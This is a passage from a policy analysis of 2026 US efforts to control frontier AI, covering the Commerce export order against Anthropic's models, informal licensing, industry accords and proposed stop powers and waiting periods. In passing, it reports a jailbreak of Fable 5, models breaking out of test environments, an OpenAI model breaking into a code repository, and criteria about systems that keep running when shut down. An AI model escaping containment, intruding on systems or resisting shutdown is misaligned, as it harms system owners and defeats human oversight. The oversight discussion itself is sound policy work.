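Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

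Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, which might take a few weeks. The jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon.

Commerce normally controls exports by publishing a rule that names a product and the countries or buyers for which exporters need a license. It can act faster and privately by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. Commerce had not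 previously used one to exclude all foreigners from a product.

Export law also applies inside the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as an export, known as a "deemed export", because the recipient could take the knowledge home. The letter extended this rule by treating the answer to a request over the internet as a release of the technology. On that reading, Anthropic needed a license before a Canadian engineer in its own office could use Mythos.

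Anthropic had no quick way to find out which users were foreign. A billing address shows where a customer lives and a network connection shows roughly where the customer is, but neither reveals citizenship. A business account can also cover thousands of employees. If, for illustration, Anthropic had 100 million foreign users and built a check that caught 99.9 percent of them, 100,000 would still get through, each a possible violation of a law that carries criminal penalties. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

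Transformer argues that officials wanted the models shut off for Americans too and knew the order would have that effect. The official's explanation supports this, because if the aim was to gain time to harden government systems, an American criminal with access to Fable was as much of a concern as a foreign one. If Transformer is right, Commerce used export law to recall a product, which is not the law's purpose.

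### Where lawyers doubt the authority

The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, finds three weak points:

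- **The item.** Commerce had previously treated a model's weights or source code as things it could control, but never the model itself. The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.
- **Remote access.** In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think it lacks that power now.
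- **The scope.** The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign person regardless of nationality or purpose.

Mayer Brown thinks the government had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but it questions whether these laws allow this remedy. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order so soon that the courts had little time to settle any of this, so the department could try the same legal theory again.

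### From orders to requests

On June 26 Commerce sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but it left Fable 5 blocked. The version without hacking safeguards thus came back first, which makes sense if officials cared more about who used a model than about how well its safeguards worked. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

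The government published no reason for the order or for its withdrawal. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, notes that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. Fable returned with tighter safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models. Outsiders therefore know roughly what Anthropic changed, but not whether those were the changes the government required.

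Also on June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this but had not ordered it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" on July 8. OpenAI released the model generally on July 9. The restriction is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account of the order, because he said that models with this sort of version number would not need review.

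In July the government became involved in choosing individual users. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which organizations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases. Constantin writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak need government approval. The denial and the reports could both be accurate if the government vets users but leaves the release date to the company. Under that arrangement, a company still could not release a model to partners the government had not accepted.

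The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the White House decided to keep it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer may share a covered model with a foreign government. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

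| Government action in 2026 | Legal basis | Did the government publish the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2, Executive Order 14409 | The president's general authority, with no specific statute | Yes |
| June 12, order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export law | No |
| June 26, request to limit GPT-5.6 | None cited | No |
| July, approval of partner lists | None cited, and the White House denies approving releases | No |
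| August, voluntary framework | Executive Order 14409 | No |

After June 12 the government relied less on legal commands, probably because it no longer needed them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export order was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, later made the threat fairly explicit. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said the government would likely use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". This evidence makes "de facto licensing" a fair description of June and July. It is less certain that the term still applies, because nobody outside the process knows what happens under the secret framework when a developer and the government disagree.

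### The accord and the task force

In the autumn the administration turned to self-regulation. On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is only Trump's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

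1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

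The companies' accord with the White House covers training as well as release, so unlike the June order, it applies to models that a developer uses only internally. But the reports go to the company's own board, not to the government. The accord creates no legal duties. It says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, while Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step, which fits Cato's general preference for industry self-regulation.

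On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the White House group's main contact for prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

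The White House group has no power of its own, but its members have other jobs through which they can cause trouble for the companies that meet with it. Michael, the group's vice chair, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the four-page memo that Judge Lin found inadequate. The FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the summer incident in which its models broke into an online repository of AI code.

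By early December the group had met with the AI companies to agree on next steps. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and wanted the oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027. The committee will judge whether the companies have kept to the accord. Until then, there is little evidence on whether the accord has changed anything inside them.

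### The case for executive control

Speed is the most obvious advantage of acting without a statute. Commerce acted three days after Fable went on sale, loosened the restriction two weeks later, and removed it within three weeks. Congress could not have passed a law in that time, and a law written before April would probably not have anticipated a model like Mythos. Transformer, which strongly criticized the June order, still agrees that private companies should not decide alone what risks society has to bear. Anthropic itself said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

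Officials may also know things that a developer does not. If the NSA learned that a foreign service was exploiting a jailbreak, it might be unable to tell Anthropic how it knew. The benchmark is classified for a similar reason, since a published test of hacking ability would show attackers what to practice and let developers train their models to pass. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous, and that this is a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

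In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the Pentagon's position on national security grounds. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but thinks the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

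Some people blame Anthropic for the June order. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). This criticism has some merit, because Anthropic had argued since April that Mythos was too dangerous for general sale, and its case for selling Fable depended entirely on safeguards it admitted were imperfect.

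The June order's effect on security is harder to establish. The official gave a version of the head-start argument, in which the government was the defender who needed time. The shutdown lasted 19 days. At the repair rate estimated earlier for open-source software, about 3.3 percent a month, maintainers would fix roughly 2 percent of known flaws in that time. Government agencies may well have patched faster, but they have published no figures. GPT-5.5, which the UK's AI Security Institute had judged comparable to Mythos at finding flaws, stayed on sale throughout the shutdown.

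### No published standard

Two weeks after the export order, the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that not even the administration knew the requirements for getting a model approved. Without a standard, a developer cannot tell whether to spend another month on safeguards, and customers do not know whether a product they rely on will be available next week.

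Cato opposes an FDA-style regulator for AI, but Londoño argued in July that the informal system might be worse. The FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks and follow procedures that Congress set and can oversee. Officials did neither for Fable. By Anthropic's account, they supported the order only with verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The government could publish its rules for reviewing AI models while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and notes that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length above which a company needed a license but kept its methods of assessing encryption classified. For AI, De Mooy suggests publishing the level of computing power or automated hacking ability that triggers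 a review. This answers most of the argument for secrecy, though a hacking threshold would be harder to define than a key length, which anyone can count.

### No practical appeal

Anthropic won in court in California, and one of its customers sued over the export order. Cato therefore went too far in October when it wrote that the executive can pull a model without publishing its reasons, and that the company then has no way to take the matter to court. But courts are slow compared with the industry. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the president's post, and by then Anthropic had started selling Fable, been forced to stop, and resumed sales.

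Requests are even harder to challenge than orders. OpenAI had no order to contest when it limited GPT-5.6, and the restriction lasted only 13 days. A company in that position would have to sue the same officials whose goodwill it needed for its next model. De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying, and that seems right.

The agencies may also lack the staff to review models well. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for the benchmark. It also notes that nobody has said what happens if the 30 days end before the testers finish. Mistaken findings are more likely under these conditions, and more likely to stand because there is no appeal.

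### Favoritism and retaliation

The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of favoritism under secret rules. The administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the public might not find out if the list of partners stays secret.

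Cato worries about speech, since a future administration could use the same powers against a model it considered "too woke" or accused of spreading misinformation. The Center for American Progress similarly fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release. The two think tanks disagree about much else, including how much regulation AI needs, so their agreement suggests that the concern is not just dislike of this president.

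Retaliation is a more concrete worry because Judge Lin held that the Pentagon's actions in February and March were punishment for criticism, though the D.C. Circuit saw only a contract dispute. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served presidents of both parties, sided with Anthropic in October. They called the designation a "sham process" and warned that governments could use it against any company that fell out of favor, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

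The evidence about the June order is more mixed. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said at the time that it might be an attack on Anthropic or just extreme caution about national security. The feud, the missing evidence and the continued sale of GPT-5.5 suggest an attack. But the government also restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, although OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and it let Anthropic's models return fairly quickly. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. Real concern about hacking probably explains most of the June order, and hostility to Anthropic may explain why officials chose such a severe measure first.

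### Who gained power

Anthropic had no public authority when it chose Glasswing's first members. Government involvement could have corrected this, but voters can only judge decisions they know about, and the government has published neither its criteria nor its list. Anthropic had at least explained why it expanded Glasswing as it did and named many of its partners.

Just Security's analysis of the executive order argues that informal control may also benefit large companies. The order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no one else, so the companies under review helped to write the rules. They also have the lawyers and contacts to negotiate with the White House, which a small laboratory lacks. If officials and the leading developers jointly decide who counts as a trusted partner, a newcomer needs approval from its competitors as well as its regulator.

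For this reason, many critics do not want the decision returned to the companies. Anthropic asked in June for a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An OpenAI executive said that no laboratory should make such decisions alone and that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Londoño wants Congress to limit reviews to significant risks and to powers that the law spells out. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the decision, a court could review it, and perhaps Congress could override it.

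## Licensing, testing and stop powers set by law

A statute could settle in advance which models need review, who reviews them, and who can stop one. Anthropic and the Commerce Department argued over these questions in private in June 2026. California already has a law on frontier models, New York and Illinois have passed their own, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies. Much of this law focuses on when a developer offers a model to outsiders. A near-AGI system that its developer uses for its own research and never sells is a harder case. Models can cause trouble before they have any customers, as several developers' models did when they broke out of test environments in 2026.

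### What a law can require, and when

A law can first intervene before training begins. Under a license requirement, the developer cannot start until an official approves. A risk assessment requirement is milder, because the developer must work out what could go wrong but can then go ahead. A law can require either one again before the developer uses the finished model internally, and once more before release.

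Other tools apply while development is under way. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it measures dangerous abilities and what it will do if a model has them. An auditor checks, usually once a year, whether the developer followed it. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the developer with roughly an employee's access, so they can watch training as it happens. A waiting period bars the developer from using a new model for a given purpose until a set number of days has passed.

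After an incident, a law can require the developer to report what happened, and it can let an official order the developer to restrict the model or switch it off.

Frameworks, reports and audits give officials information, but only licenses, waiting periods and stop orders let them delay or stop a model. Officials who have only information must persuade the company or use another law, as the Commerce Department did with export law.

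### What counts as deployment

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when it is shared mainly for development or evaluation. Developers must publish a report on each new model when they deploy it, so they don't have to publish one for a model they never deploy.

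Other duties in SB 53 do apply to internal use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

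Late amendments made those summaries confidential, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final text, a loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone. If an internal model broke into another company's servers and injured nobody, the developer might have nothing to report, unless the damage was catastrophic or the model had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

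The revenue test leaves a larger gap. A laboratory funded by investors that sells nothing may never earn $500 million a year. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not need a framework or have to submit summaries, however capable its model was. Using revenue is a reasonable way to spare small businesses, but it is a poor measure of danger when the model is not for sale.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

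The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to a general-purpose model once its developer places it on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model would usually be excluded, though a regulator could argue that a model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe is essential to that product. Under the Act, developers disclose their risks directly to regulators, whereas California's SB 53 relies more on publication (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

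Two bills in Congress treat internal use very differently. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte, borrows California's definition of "deploy" almost word for word. But it would require a developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model internally, and it counts any loss of control as an incident, even if no one is injured. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's main duties would fall on developers that, over three years, had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million. These thresholds would cover some of the laboratories that California's law misses, but not one with no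 revenue.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by the Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. It covers only companies that offer a model to third parties and earn at least $500 million from it, so a developer that sold nothing would be exempt. If a company sold one model and kept a stronger one for internal use, the stronger one might still be covered, because the bill defines covered systems by what they cost to develop, whether or not anyone can buy them. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which is often when a developer first learns what a new model will do.

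### Two proposals that begin before release

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give matching accounts of them:

1. Developers assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release.
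2. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, test the models. Officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model cannot help build later ones until a waiting period ends.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching safety and security.

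Amodei suggests that CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models, could set the thresholds, but he proposes no values. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for carelessness.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September that would outlaw artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

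| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Does it reach a model that is never sold? | Can officials stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Framework, incident reports | Yes, if the developer's revenue is high enough | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Framework, faster incident reports | Partly, since its duties fall on the developer and not on a sale | No |
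| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | As far as the company's own framework does | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports | Usually not | Yes, on the European market |
| Amodei's principles | Outline only | Assessment, testing, evaluators, waiting period, thresholds | Yes, from the start of training | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Introduced | Ban, and a pause until an agency exists | Yes, if the ban on development survives in the text | Yes |

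Current laws require at most paperwork for a model that is never sold. Amodei's outline would cover every stage of such a model's life, but there are reasons to doubt that Anthropic will fight for it. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI noted that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make the stronger version a top priority, but Bullock expects the company to oppose it in practice.

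### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's most unusual idea is the waiting period. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety and security research would probably be exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement and give people time to study a model before it is used to develop its successor. Amodei likens it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

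That wait is about as long as the interval between releases. OpenAI's four main releases from GPT-5.5 in April to GPT-6.2 Astra in November came 77, 56 and 75 days apart. Anthropic's four versions of Mythos, from April 7 to November 9, came an average of 72 days apart. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18, but models released that close together are probably variants of one system.

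Suppose a developer finishes training a new model every 72 days. With a 60-day wait, each model could help build its immediate successor for only 12 days. With a 90-day wait, it could help build only the model after that. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would leave 58 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). The voluntary wait therefore limits the use of models to build their successors much less than the proposed law would.

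A wait would matter most if AI research began to accelerate sharply. In the earlier example where *r* is 2, the first doubling of capability takes six months and each later one takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. In theory, every future doubling would then fit into about 20 months (6 ÷ (1 − 0.71)). If each doubling depended on help from the model before it, a 90-day wait would make each one take at least three months, so they could not all fit into that period. But the wait would not limit the size of each step, and older models would keep working throughout.

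Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed wait is too short and would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. The wait could also be hard to enforce, because a developer could divide its progress into steps each too small to count as "significantly more capable". Officials would also need to know which model the company's researchers were using on a given day, which would be hard to learn without evaluators on site.

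### A ban that might also catch AGI

The reach of the Sanders–Casar bill depends on its definition of superintelligence, and published descriptions of that definition differ. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The law firm Crowell & Moring lists more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill.

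The word "match" in the summary extends the ban to Shane Legg's minimal AGI, which by definition matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, although Legg keeps the word "superintelligence" for something far beyond it. A near-AGI system might qualify too, since the summary does not require a system to match people at everything. The summary also includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach this level, so a developer could not avoid the ban by adding safeguards that it could remove.

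Some models already on sale could meet the criteria Crowell & Moring describes. GPT-6 Astra has broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, and OpenAI's agents complete many of its research tasks. The outcome would depend largely on whether a system had to meet all of the criteria or just one.

The wording matters because the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". If the sponsors want to ban only systems that exceed all human control, they should remove "match". If they also want to stop AGI, they should say so in the title, since many people who would support the narrower ban might not support one that covers AGI.

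### The case for requiring permission

Companies need approval before they sell a new drug or put an airliner into service, and Amodei wants compliance with AI safety rules to be just as compulsory. The argument rests on the scale of the possible harm, because a lawsuit would be an inadequate remedy after a model had helped somebody kill thousands of people or shut down a power grid. The danger is well supported for hacking, where public testers have measured what the models can do. Harm can also begin while a developer is using a model internally, in which case permission tied to release would come too late.

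The next claim is that companies will not hold back enough on their own, because one company's restraint, even when sincere, does not slow the others. There is some recent evidence for this. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and also paused general releases of new frontier models. Google released a Gemini 4 model during that period.

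The weak point is the assumption that officials can tell which models to block. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can yet judge a model's future dangers reliably, and that approving models one by one could let companies continue dangerously with official approval. The UK's institute is among the best public testers in the world, yet it wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest network, although it measured that ability well once a model had it.

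To license a model responsibly, an official needs good evidence that it is safe, and current tests cannot provide that for a system as general as near-AGI. A stop order requires only good evidence of danger, which testers have shown they can find. The case for testing and stop powers is therefore stronger than the case for full licensing. Officials would still have to see the evidence in time, which for an internal model almost certainly means having evaluators inside the company.

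### Capture and expertise

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that regulating companies with "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece from a conservative site, alleges that people with financial or personal ties to Anthropic dominate the organizations that would do the auditing. Bullock makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic lobbies for weak rules while its leader praises strong ones. Both complaints are reasons to keep the companies' money and drafts away from whoever checks the companies.

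The FRONTIER Act would require private auditors of the largest developers to hold a federal license and to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An auditor could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. This gives auditors a reason to be strict. But a developer may still pay the auditor of its framework, as companies do in financial auditing, where the arrangement has a mixed record.

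Expert evaluators are harder to find than independent ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, under one proposed federal framework, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The strength of such a rule would depend on the evaluator's staff. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A small, well-paid public team seems realistic for that number of companies. However, CAISSI has not been stable enough to support such a team reliably. It has changed its name twice and recently lost leaders and staff. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how these changes have affected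 its capacity.

Companies can also comply with a law in form only. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic produced one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements for them that a determined company would find hard to game.

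### Thresholds that age

Most of these rules decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training, because a developer knows that figure before it starts. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that Hot Air gives for today's frontier models, so over time it covers models that are no longer remarkable. A threshold can also miss capable models. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year, a developer could match a 10^26 model with roughly a tenth of the computation after two years, and SB 53 would not cover the result.

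Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers have increasingly improved models by letting them reason for longer when they answer, which a threshold based on training computation does not measure. SB 53 partly allows for newer methods by counting the computation used in later rounds of training, but it does not count the computation the model uses after training.

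Legislators can let an agency update the computing threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to take better algorithms into account but lets them only raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Capability thresholds of the kind Amodei wants would avoid this problem, but they would make it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the law applies. A sensible compromise would use computing power to decide which models officials test and the test results to decide what happens next.

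### Foreign rivals

American law does not bind Chinese laboratories, and Hot Air argues that a slowdown would hand China the lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. The estimate given earlier for Kimi K3 was a lag of a little over four months in general ability, so a single 90-day delay could use up most of that lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

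AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing frontier development in the US would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less valuable secrets to steal. This is plausible for companies that follow closely, but less so for any that have begun to make their own advances. Amodei would combine the domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and on Chinese access to foreign data centers.

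The objection is stronger against a long pause than against testing that runs while developers keep working. It is also weaker for a model that stays inside one company. If someone steals that model's weights, the United States loses its lead anyway, so rules that force the developer to protect the weights help preserve the lead.

### What the Constitution allows

American courts have treated some computer code as speech since the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules then in force for publishing encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anybody has spoken. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued a final ruling. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing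 a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

A company that runs a model only on its own computers publishes nothing, so it probably has the weakest claim to free-speech protection. A developer that wants to publish its weights has a stronger claim, and a company whose license depended on what its chatbot told people about politics would have the strongest. A law about hacking or weapons is therefore much more likely to survive a court challenge than one about a model's opinions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state board that licensed films to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. Congress should give AI developers both protections in any case, given how little recourse they had in 2026.

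In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency must point to clear authorization from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic and political significance. A licensing system built out of export law is vulnerable to that objection. The FRONTIER Act is much less vulnerable because it would grant the emergency power explicitly. The rule is therefore mainly an argument for passing a statute. It also complicates Amodei's thresholds, since Congress would have to describe clearly enough to satisfy a court what the agency should measure.

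### Who can use the power to stop

A stop power is of little use if nobody is in a position to exercise it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge the decision and halt it while doing so can still change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable for failing to act. The paper proposes three measures.

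The first is to name the person who makes each important decision, including decisions made long before release. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether it could still reverse the decision. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker but not the objectors, so that junior staff could object safely.

The second is a supervisor inside the company with the power to halt work. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay and can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and then freeze a product. Anthropic's evaluators can inspect and publish. Under the proposal, all participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for supervisors, who could halt very large training runs, releases of highly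 capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. These powers do not clearly cover a developer that uses a finished model it does not sell to design the next one.

The third measure helps with this by having each laboratory publish how long it took to build a model, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule, set in advance, for which checks must be finished before the next step. This improves on a fixed waiting period. A 60-day wait would let a model start building its successor with 40 days of checking left if the review takes 100 days, and would delay the developer for no reason if it takes 30. A long review can still miss something. Both times are also open to manipulation, so the proposal has the supervisor measure them.

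A laboratory could publish the names and the two times without any law. A binding stop would need a contract at first and a statute to last, since a company can end a contract it dislikes. Even a regulator with formal powers may not use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

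Le Pogam asks who controls the official with the kill switch. The Kill Switch Act would set some limits. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force during the review. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could then challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, and the Secretary would have to explain it to Congress. Anthropic had none of these safeguards in June. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, enough to matter even to a frontier developer.

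### Access tiers run by a regulator

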